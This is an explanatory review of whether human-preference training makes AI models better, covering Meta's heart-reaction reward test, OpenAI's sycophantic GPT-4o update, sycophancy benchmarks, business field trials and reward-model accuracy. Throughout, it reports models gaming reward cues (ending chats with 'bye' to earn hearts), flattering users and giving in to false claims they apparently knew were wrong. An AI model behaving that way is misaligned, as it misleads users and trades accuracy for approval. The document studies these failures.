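Meta tested adding users' reactions to the reward used in training. Users of its chatbot can leave hearts on messages, and do so on about 0.1% of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with this reward, a helpfulness reward based on annotators' choices, and a safety reward. They made three versions that differed only in the weight given to the heart reward. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

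| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Reward scores have no zero point, so the differences in score are more informative than these percentages. If the scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale used to train the reward model, drops of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 52% and 56% of the time, respectively. The stronger version was therefore noticeably but not drastically less helpful by annotators' standards. The gain in hearts was also small in absolute terms, from about 0.10% of messages to 0.13%.

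The farewells are a clear case of a model exploiting a surface cue. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The stronger version began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending love!", and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. In one example, a user greeted the assistant and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

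The length of these models' responses hardly changed, so they didn't get more hearts by writing more. They became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People may want a warmer tone in such conversations, but the reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals. The experiment didn't measure whether the models agreed with users' mistakes, so it is better evidence about warmth and flattery than about false agreement.

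### The GPT-4o update

The most prominent case of sycophancy in a commercial product came from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

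In testing, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's own evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured it either. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

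The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Its second account, published on May 2, added details of the reward. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before launches and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when metrics look good.

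These accounts are good evidence that users' approval can be a poor safeguard, because the same kind of signal that probably helped cause the problem also made the update look successful in the trial. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, published no measurements, and didn't report results for a version trained without the thumbs signal. OpenAI still considers that signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

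### Asking people after they know the outcome

Feedback can be more reliable if people give it after seeing the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS*, using a simulated shop like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, a paper by the same team. A customer who rates an assistant straight after a conversation has to predict whether the purchase will turn out well, so the assistant can earn a high rating by making the customer too optimistic. To remove this incentive, the researchers simulated the purchase and showed the customer whether the product met their needs before asking for a rating. A large Llama model played the customer during training.

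Two hundred people then each shopped with one of two assistants, both based on Llama-3-8B. One had learned from immediate ratings and the other from ratings given after the outcome.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on delayed feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
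| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for a product that lacks what the customer needed, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product. One assistant led people to much worse decisions, but they rated the two almost equally before they knew the outcome, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

Delayed feedback reduced sycophancy much less outside the shop. On one benchmark, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the one trained on delayed feedback 0.667. The method also works best when the outcome is clear and comes quickly. If an assistant encourages someone to leave a job, that person may not know for years whether the advice was good, and simulating those years would be largely guesswork.

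### How sycophantic are current models?

In tests, models from 2026 still give in to users, and how often they do depends heavily on the model and the kind of pressure. The tests compare finished products, so they can't show how much of this behaviour comes from preference training.

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had an AI play a confidently wrong user who keeps arguing for up to 25 turns. The user's question contained a false factual premise in one set of 100 conversations, for example that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and a stereotype in another set. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's claim as true.

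| Model | False premise, within 5 turns (%) | Within 25 turns (%) | Stereotype, within 5 turns (%) | Within 25 turns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The false-premise figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model didn't give the correct position at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its own result. Few people argue for 25 turns, so the five-turn figures are closer to ordinary use, and they are still high for false premises. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the turns in which the model gave in, so users often hadn't persuaded it.

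A single sycophancy score can mislead, because a model that resists one kind of pressure may give in to another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, for verdicts on 240 moral scenarios, objected, and asked again. They compared the results with a control that left out the objection. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 25.5 points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 4.0 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten of the models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. Claude Opus 5 held firm under both. Changing an answer isn't always a fault. On arithmetic problems, one model reworked its answer under pressure and corrected itself, while another dropped correct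 answers without showing any work.

Assistants show little sign of becoming steadily less sycophantic over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in version 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in version 3.0. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more considerations for their view than against it, with no significant trend in this imbalance since 2024.

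Models that people like more aren't necessarily more sycophantic. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested 17 models, which reversed their stance at rates from 5.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) to 55.7% (Mistral-7B). Among the 12 with scores on LMArena, which are based on people's votes, those with higher scores reversed their stance much less often. The higher-scoring models were probably also more capable, so this doesn't show how training on votes would affect any one model.

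Part of the problem arises after training, when a product gives the model information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

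## Do people get more done with preference-trained assistants?

In several live trials, companies got better results from models trained with a carefully chosen reward than from models trained only to imitate good examples. The rewards were mostly based on clicks or checked facts, and none were based on raters' approval, so the trials are only indirect evidence about ordinary preference training.

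A direct test would randomly assign people a version of the same assistant from before or after preference training, then measure how much work they finished and how good it was. Most field trials instead compare people who have AI with people who don't. For example, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers rated Alibaba's service agents higher when the agents had an AI assistant, but came back with the same problem about as often. Such comparisons combine the effects of pretraining, SFT, preference training and product design, so nobody can tell from them how much preference training contributed.

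### Training on clicks

The largest comparison of training methods comes from advertising. Facebook advertisers can ask an AI tool to rewrite an ad, then run up to five versions of the text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) compared two models for this tool. Both began as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained with RLHF. The first was then fine-tuned to imitate ads that either a larger model or contractors had rewritten. The second, AdLlama, had the same fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

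AdLlama's reward came from the performance of past ads. Advertisers had often tested several texts with the same image, title and target audience, so the team paired these texts and marked the one with more clicks per view as preferred. They fitted a reward model to these pairs and trained AdLlama as in ordinary RLHF, but added a penalty for length because the model tended to write too much.

A ten-week trial in early 2024 randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to one of the two models. Those with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate, about 3.3% of views compared with 3.1% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the true increase could be much smaller or larger.

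Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, though no more ads overall. They apparently liked its suggestions better. Meta's delivery system favors the versions that perform best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving it more versions to choose from. Clicks are only a step towards what advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to train on purchases, but these were too rare to give a reliable signal. A click also doesn't show that the ad was useful to the person who saw it.

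Tencent ran a shorter test on a model that rewrites video ads after moderators reject them for breaking the platform's rules. In *R³*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model after SFT with the same model after further reinforcement learning. The reward depended on whether an automatic detector still found a violation, how many sentences the model had changed, and whether an AI judge considered the new text coherent. Over three days of live traffic, the share of rewrites that complied with the rules rose from 83.9% to 86.5%, and the rate at which advertisers adopted them rose by 21%. The adoption result is more useful because adoption wasn't part of the reward, but the team gave no sample size and withheld the actual adoption rates.

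An offline test at Tencent showed why the reward needed several parts. When the team rewarded only compliance, the compliance rate rose from 82.6% to 89.9%, but the average number of sentences the model changed per ad also rose, from 7.7 to 11.3. An advertiser might well reject an ad that was legal but no longer resembled the original.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a larger effect for Javo, a sales agent from Tannenbaum's own company. Javo's training included DPO on pairs of sales messages, in which the preferred message had come before a sign of progress such as a booking. In a randomised trial on 100 websites, visitors who chatted with Javo were 21.6% more likely to buy or take a similar step than those who chatted with a general-purpose model. However, the trial can't show what DPO added, because the two agents were built on different base models and Javo had also learned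 from 1.65 million examples of sales conversations.

### Training on verified claims

In customer support, a persuasive but wrong answer can cost the customer money. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, built an agent at the company T-Tech to answer questions about a bank's referral bonuses. It could look up the customer's records and search the programme's rules before answering, and could pass the conversation to a human operator.

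Training such an agent to copy the operators' past replies would teach it to state things it had no way of knowing, because operators could see records that the agent couldn't. The team used an AI checker to compare 8,680 factual claims from those replies with the sources available to the agent, and the checker could fully verify only 74.8% of them. Lin and colleagues' model had learned to do the same from biographies written with the help of a search tool.

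The team therefore trained two versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in other ways. One imitated 8,178 support sessions conducted by GPT-5.5, from which the researchers had removed answers with detected hallucinations. The other learned by reinforcement learning on 4,270 past conversations, with the reward

R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + b) · w

Here p measures how well the sources the agent looked up support its claims, and c measures how many of the operator's verified claims the agent included, and is lower if the agent missed the point of the question. The bonus b encourages the agent to consult the relevant rules, and w lowers the reward if the agent breaks them or rambles. Like the factuality rewards described earlier, this one balances accuracy against detail. Because p multiplies the coverage score, an agent can't fully make up for unsupported claims by adding more information.

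A nine-day trial randomly assigned each of 19,118 customers to one of five systems. Expert reviewers checked 800 conversations for each of the three trained models, without knowing which system they were judging.

| System | Conversations closed without a human | Change in operators' time per customer | Conversations with a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scripted bot | 63.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.2% | −29.2% | – |
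| Trained by imitation | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Rewarded for operators' style | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Rewarded for verified claims | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The agent rewarded for verified claims made fewer than a third as many critical errors as the one trained by imitation, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Reviewers found unsupported claims in 0.6% of its answers, compared with 5.0% for the imitation model. Its lead in closed conversations was much smaller, at 2.2 points. That gap is probably real, because with about 3,800 customers in each group it is roughly two and a half standard errors if each customer counts once. GPT-5.5 closed about as many conversations without special training, so the main benefits of the in-house model were accuracy and lower running costs.

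The two trained models differed in their data and in how many of their parameters the team adjusted, as well as in their reward. A separate offline experiment gives a cleaner comparison. An AI judge checked written answers for unsupported or distorted claims and broken rules. It flagged 13.6% of the imitation model's answers, and 9.4% after Stoianov and colleagues added reinforcement learning to that model. GPT-5.5 was the judge both in training and in this test, which may have exaggerated the improvement, but three other judge models also ranked the final agent above the imitation model.

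### A preferred style and a worse result

The fourth system in the table shows how a plausible measure of helpfulness can mislead developers. The team sorted past conversations into 15 common scenarios and wrote a template for each, based on how operators usually structured their replies. They then trained a model with a reward for supporting its claims, matching the template and addressing the customer's question.

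An AI judge preferred the style-trained model's answers to the final agent's in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. On 1,500 other pairs of answers, the judge agreed reasonably well with the majority of three people (a kappa of 0.63, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). But in the live trial, the style-trained model left 21.4% of conversations for human operators, compared with 15.6% for the final agent, and saved operators less than half as much time.

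The judge's task was to pick the answer that better matched the template, so its preference isn't the same as a customer's approval. The models also differed in more than style, because the final agent's reward included checks based on experts' complaints. In the offline test, the style-trained model wrote an answer in 78.2% of conversations and the final agent in 88.9%. Comparing two written answers doesn't show how often each model fails to write one, and the difference in those rates may explain part of the difference in the live trial.

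Another automatic measure gave the wrong ranking. A second AI judge, which checked whether each response addressed the customer's need, scored the imitation model at 80.4% and the final agent at 71.5%, but in live use the final agent closed more conversations and made fewer serious errors.

Stoianov and colleagues next ran an eight-day test of the final agent against the old bot, with about 17,500 conversations for each. The final agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without an operator, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. A conversation can also close because the customer gives up, but the rate of repeat contacts within 48 hours was lower with the final agent, at 28.9% compared with 34.1%. Expert reviewers found at least one error in 9.3% of the final agent's conversations and 25.9% of the old bot's.

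Customers' ratings didn't reflect these improvements. The mean rating fell from 4.45 to 4.38, and negative ratings rose from 18.8% to 20.4%, though neither change was statistically significant. A company that relied on these ratings would have had no reason to replace the old bot. Customers rated only about one conversation in ten, and some may have been reacting to the news that they wouldn't get a bonus. This test also replaced the whole system, including its tools and reference documents, so the gains can't all be attributed to training.

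### When rejected answers were acceptable

Feedback from people at work isn't necessarily good data for preference training. In another T-Tech project, a model suggested the next action in support operators' software, such as clicking a button or sending a message. The operator could accept the suggestion or do something else. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) used these choices for DPO, with the operator's own action as preferred and the model's suggestion as rejected.

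DPO lowered the model's accuracy at predicting what operators had done in past conversations from 76.0% after SFT to 70.0%, and a related preference method lowered it to 68.7%. The offline test counted most actions as correct only if they exactly matched the operator's, so some "errors" may have been acceptable alternatives. The study didn't test the DPO model on live customers.

The researchers suspect that the feedback was too noisy. After reviewing samples from 9,370 rejected suggestions, they estimated that 37.2% had been acceptable. Operators had often just softened a message or made an optional check first, but DPO treated the original suggestion as the worse choice. The preference pairs also came only from cases where an operator had stepped in, and many pairs favored the same few actions. The model could therefore lower its loss by choosing those actions more often, without learning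 when they were appropriate.

The same corrections helped when the model simply imitated them. Adding 40,000 corrected actions to 170,000 ordinary examples raised accuracy from 14.9% to 25.7% on cases that operators had previously rejected, with almost no loss on ordinary ones. The Olmo team found the reverse, that copying the preferred answers hurt the model and contrasting them with rejected ones helped. The results probably differ because Olmo's rejected answers came from a much weaker model and were usually worse than the preferred ones, while many of the rejected support actions were fine.

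### Clicks and checked facts are not approval

These trials show that reinforcement learning can improve results in a real business when the reward is close to what the business wants. None of them trained an assistant on raters' judgments of which answer was better and then measured whether its users got more done. The doubt about ordinary preference training is whether its reward is close enough to the desired result.

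Meta's advertising trial comes closest to answering this question. Jiang and colleagues treat each decision to click or not as a small piece of human feedback, and place their method between RLHF and training on verifiable rewards. But someone who clicks on an ad is acting on it, not judging how well it is written, and for the advertiser the click is part of the result. A rater's preference for a chatbot's explanation of a tax rule is not such a result, and the explanation may still lead the user to fill in the form incorrectly.

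In its live test of heart reactions, Meta trained on users' approval but didn't measure whether users accomplished more. In a shop experiment, Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate ratings led people to make worse decisions, though the purchases weren't real.

Without direct trials, researchers can at least check whether people prefer the tools that help them most. If people do, training assistants on those preferences should tend to make users more productive.

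### Programmers' preferences and their speed

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 243 programmers, most of them students. Each had 35 minutes to solve as many coding tasks as possible, either with one of seven models or with no AI. Some models suggested code as the person typed, and others answered questions in a chat. The researchers recorded how long each task took, how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from the chat, and how helpful they rated the model afterwards.

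The times and helpfulness ratings in the table combine the two forms of help. Programmers without AI averaged 400 seconds per task.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies with code copied | Helpfulness (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

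People who used CodeLlama-34b worked faster than those who used the smaller CodeLlama model, but they accepted its suggestions less often and rated it less helpful. Their comments point to two likely reasons. Many complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code or were in the wrong programming language, and the chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models. Disliking slow replies is reasonable, but a developer who trained a model on this feedback could mistake that dislike for a judgment about the code.

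Programmers rated chat as much more helpful than suggestions that appeared while they typed, although the two had similar effects on their speed.

The evidence for a mismatch is limited. GPT-3.5 did best on both speed and preference, so the two rankings differ only in the order of the CodeLlama models. The gap between those models' acceptance rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and so could CodeLlama-34b's advantage over no AI (p = 0.12). No model significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. GPT-4o, which the researchers added later without random assignment, had the highest helpfulness rating at 6.9 but saved no more time than GPT-3.5. The models also differed in size, pretraining and speed, so the study can't show how preference training affected any of them.

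Whether programmers keep a suggestion may be a better signal of its value than whether they accept it, because they often accept one just to look at it properly and then delete it. When Mozannar and colleagues checked the code up to a minute later, suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and GPT-3.5 were more likely to remain unchanged than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the differences in speed.

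### Time that people only think they save

People may also misjudge how much an assistant has helped them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants, using short tasks such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medallists. In one study, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without an AI chatbot, while others did the tasks.

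| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted well how long they would take without AI, but with AI they took twice as long as they expected. The measured time saving from AI was too small to distinguish from zero, and on the easier tasks AI made people ten seconds slower. People spent more time writing prompts than reading replies, even though they copied 41% of the prompts straight from the instructions.

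They also overestimated how much mental effort AI would save, predicting 0.90 points on a seven-point scale when the measured saving was 0.62. This time they judged the effort of using AI correctly but overestimated how hard the tasks would be to do alone.

AI may still save time on longer work. A task that takes a minute leaves little time to save, and much of the delay came from typing into a chat window. But Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI unexpectedly slowed professional software developers by 19%, so the problem isn't confined to trivial tasks.

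Experience with AI didn't correct the mistake. In another of the studies, the researchers assigned people to do two easy tasks either with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two more. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also more likely to believe that AI was faster. If users can't tell whether an assistant saved them time on a task they have just finished, their thumbs-up is weak evidence that it did. A reward model trained on such reactions would have trouble learning which answers save time.

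## On which tasks does approval track quality?

Approval is a good guide to quality when raters can check an answer quickly and do so, as with a summary of a short text in front of them. It is a poor guide to the quality of long programs, specialist answers and advice whose results come later. On questions of value, approval may be part of what quality means, in which case quality depends partly on whose approval is counted.

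Three properties explain most of this difference between tasks. The first is how much time and skill a rater needs to check an answer. The second is whether surface cues correlate with correctness, because a rater who doesn't check has little else to judge by. The third is whether the consequences of a bad answer appear while the rater is still judging, as when a program crashes.

A simple calculation shows how these properties interact. Suppose a rater compares a right answer with a wrong one. With probability c, the rater checks both and picks the right one. Otherwise the rater follows surface cues, which favor the right answer with probability s. Then

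P(right answer preferred) = c + (1 − c)s

If raters check a fifth of the time, and always choose correctly when they do, the outcome depends on how often they prefer the right answer without checking. If they prefer it 70% of the time, it wins 76% of all comparisons. If they prefer it 50% of the time, it wins 60%, and if they prefer it 30% of the time, it wins only 44%. In the last case, training would tend to make wrong answers more common, and raters would have to check at least 29% of the time to prevent this. Errors with visible consequences have the same effect as more frequent checking, because raters notice them without looking for them.

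### Summaries with the source at hand

Two years before InstructGPT, OpenAI tried preference training on summarisation, a task that is easy to check. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Labellers compared summaries of the same post and chose the one that most faithfully conveyed it to someone who couldn't read the original. The team fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train the summariser with PPO.

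Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those by the posts' own authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still. Its summaries were preferred to the authors' about 65% of the time even after the team adjusted for length. Length explained about a third of its advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

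The researchers also judged some of the pairs themselves. Labellers agreed with them 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, so a labeller matched a researcher's choice about as often as another researcher did. When labellers rated accuracy, coverage and coherence separately, the trained models scored higher on all three, with the largest gain in coverage. These are still human judgments, but a careful reader can check whether a summary matches a short post.

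The reward model's scores reflected some of this care. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When an edit improved a summary and also made it shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. Training too hard against an earlier reward model eventually produced summaries that labellers liked less, so overoptimisation can occur even on an easy task.

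### Reward models by subject

Several benchmarks measure how often reward models score a correct answer above a wrong one. These benchmarks indicate what training would reinforce. Raters may choose differently, because a reward model can encode facts that a rater doesn't know.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built Preference Proxy Evaluations by having four models answer each question 32 times. They checked the answers against answer keys or tests, dropped most questions that a model nearly always got right or wrong, and paired correct answers with wrong ones from the same model. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) wrote right and wrong answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder by having reward models pick the one good answer out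 of four.

For each benchmark, the table shows the accuracy of the model with the highest average when the benchmark's paper appeared. The tests and models differ, so only comparisons within a column mean much.

| Subject | Preference Proxy Evaluations (chance 50%) | RM-Bench (chance 50%) | RewardBench 2 (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | – | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Knowledge and facts | 77% | 69.5% | 84.6% |
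| Mathematics | 79% | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Code | 68% | 54.5% | – |
| Precise format instructions | 62% | – | 66.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 59% | – | – |

Safety is probably the easiest quality for raters to judge, because a refusal looks nothing like a harmful answer. In mathematics and code, a single wrong step can be hard to see.

Frick and colleagues also tested a naive model that picks the longer answer. It was right 48% to 52% of the time on knowledge, mathematics, science and format instructions, so length was almost useless as a sign of correctness. On code it was right only 31% of the time, so raters who favor longer answers there would do worse than chance.

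In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, correctness barely affected a reward model's score. The model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a wrong version with an extra clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

When the wrong answer had the more appealing style, the best model on RM-Bench was right only 46.6% of the time overall, 30.7% in code and 28.4% in mathematics. Answers differed less in length in these two subjects than in chat. Concise programs averaged about 500 tokens and formatted ones about 660, compared with 40 and over 400 for chat answers. A modest difference in style was apparently enough to decide the comparison because the model was so poor at identifying which program worked.

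Later reward models do much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model scores 82.6% on RM-Bench, compared with 64.7% for a predecessor of the same size, and 75.1% on the correctness part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, compared with 62.5%. The annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code, so the gains fit the idea that better checking produces better labels. But the developers also used 26 million preference pairs, so the checks may not account for most of the gains.

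A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better assistant. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on their benchmark strongly predicted how well a reward model could pick the best of 16 answers (a correlation of 0.87). Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of how good an assistant became when the reward model was used to train it with PPO. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good assistants, and some high scorers gave poor results because they came from a different model family than the assistant.

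Frick and colleagues measured people's approval of nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained with DPO on pairs chosen by a different reward model, by collecting 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. The most popular version scored 38 points higher than the original, enough to win about 55% of votes against it. Four versions scored slightly lower than the original, within the margin of error. A reward model's accuracy at predicting people's votes was a better guide to these results than its accuracy at finding correct answers. Its accuracy in its weakest categories was also more informative than its average accuracy, perhaps because an assistant in training can exploit any subject that the reward model judges badly.

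### Checks that people skip

Being able to check a claim helps only if raters actually check it. Evidence on this comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X. Users propose corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate them. A correction appears publicly only if raters with differing political views find it helpful.

Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note. They asked 382 other people how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. Posts rated easiest to check received a public note 9.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for those rated hardest. For claims that were both hard to check and believable, the rate was 4.6%.

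Users proposed notes for difficult claims as often as for easy ones, but notes on difficult claims received fewer ratings. Each extra point of difficulty on a five-point scale was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings for the leading note. Most of the drop was in "helpful" ratings, and unfavorable ratings did not change significantly, so raters seem to have skipped these notes rather than disagreed with them.

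The pattern could have other causes. Notes on difficult claims contained fewer links, so some may have been less convincing. The difficult claims may also have been true more often, though an AI fact-checker found no significant sign of that. Two people rating the same post hardly agreed on its difficulty, but such noise would more likely hide the pattern than create it.

Voluntary feedback from users is the closest parallel in preference training, since users can also ignore an answer that is hard to judge. A developer who trains on their reactions could collect plenty of data on easy questions and little on hard ones. Paid annotators can't skip a comparison as easily, but they can submit a verdict without checking the answers.

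### Hard questions and unsettled ones

Raters may split evenly on a question because it is hard or because it is unsettled. A hard question, such as whether a patient can safely combine two drugs, has an answer that raters can't reach in the time available. If they split on it, one group is wrong. An unsettled question, such as whether a eulogy should include a joke about the dead person's cooking, has no agreed answer, and raters who split on it may want different things.

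When raters disagree, giving them more time and better evidence helps show why. If their verdicts then converge on the answer the evidence supports, the question was hard, but if informed people still disagree, at least part of it is unsettled. In the Skywork annotation study, help from a model raised agreement much more on objective tasks than on subjective ones. Retrieved examples of earlier labels helped on both, although on subjective tasks they may have conveyed a convention rather than a right answer.

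For hard questions, developers can improve the ratings by hiring specialists, running the code or showing raters the sources. For questions with no settled answer, they have to decide whose preferences count or let users choose. If raters disagree about how a eulogy should be written, for example, a majority vote would give everyone the kind the larger group prefers.

Approval is only part of quality even on unsettled questions, because some ratings barely reflect a view. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. The reply may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers accept that such ratings can still be useful, since someone who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can learn. But they put more trust in views that are consistent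 and predict what the person chooses.

A single reward score also can't distinguish a mediocre answer from a divisive one. If half the raters give an answer 20 and half give it 80, the average is 50, the same as if every rater had given it 50. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, built a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores, which can have several peaks. The scores formed more distinct peaks when human raters disagreed more.

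Some questions have many equally good answers. Malik and colleagues include requests such as naming a color of the rainbow, where "red" and "green" are both right. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favoring one correct answer over another, since training on that preference would only make answers less varied.

Political questions are often both hard and unsettled. Whether to raise a tax depends on values, but how much money it would bring in is a factual question. In a 2025 *Science* study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, methods that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. The study measured changes of mind rather than approval, but it shows why a user's agreement isn't enough even on a contested issue. Developers can learn little about what a user values from agreement won by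 false claims.

### The tasks compared

The table lists tasks from the easiest to check to those with no agreed answer. The order is approximate because the studies used different raters, models and measures.

| Task | Cost of checking | Do surface cues go with quality? | Do consequences show in time? | Does approval track quality? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary, source at hand | Low | Partly, since longer summaries cover more | Mostly | Yes, with trained labellers, in Stiennon and colleagues' study |
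| Openly offensive or dangerous replies | Low | Yes, the wording shows the problem | Mostly | Usually, but raters miss unequal treatment that appears only across prompts |
| Common myths | Low | Partly, since many myths are familiar | Sometimes | Fairly well; RLHF greatly raised InstructGPT's truthfulness on them |
| Format instructions | Low for a program, tedious by eye | No | Yes, if someone counts | Mixed; reward models make many errors |
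| Fiction for general readers | Low | Style is part of quality | Yes, as they read | Largely, though trained writers have different tastes |
| Mathematics with a definite answer | Moderate | No | Only if the rater recalculates | Mixed; style can outweigh correctness in Liu and colleagues' test |
| Long programs | High | Not reliably; longer can be worse | Partly, if the rater runs good tests | Poorly; students accepted nearly half of the wrong programs after RLHF |
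| Specialist questions | High | Weakly | Rarely | Poorly for lay raters, and experts often disagree |
| Personal advice | High | Warmth and agreement can mislead | Rarely | Poorly in a simulated shop; no direct test on major life decisions |
| Forecasts | Impossible until the event | Unknown | No | No direct evidence; placed by analogy with advice |
| Contested values | No agreed answer to check | Not applicable | Rarely | Approval may be part of quality, if it is stable and informed |

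### Cases that don't fit

Format instructions are the clearest exception. A program can immediately check whether an answer avoids the letter "u", yet the best model on RewardBench 2 picked the compliant answer only 66.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4 did so 41.9% of the time. Both did far better on factual errors, which are usually harder to check. A reward model that scores an answer in one pass doesn't run even an easy check, and a human rater may not count words either.

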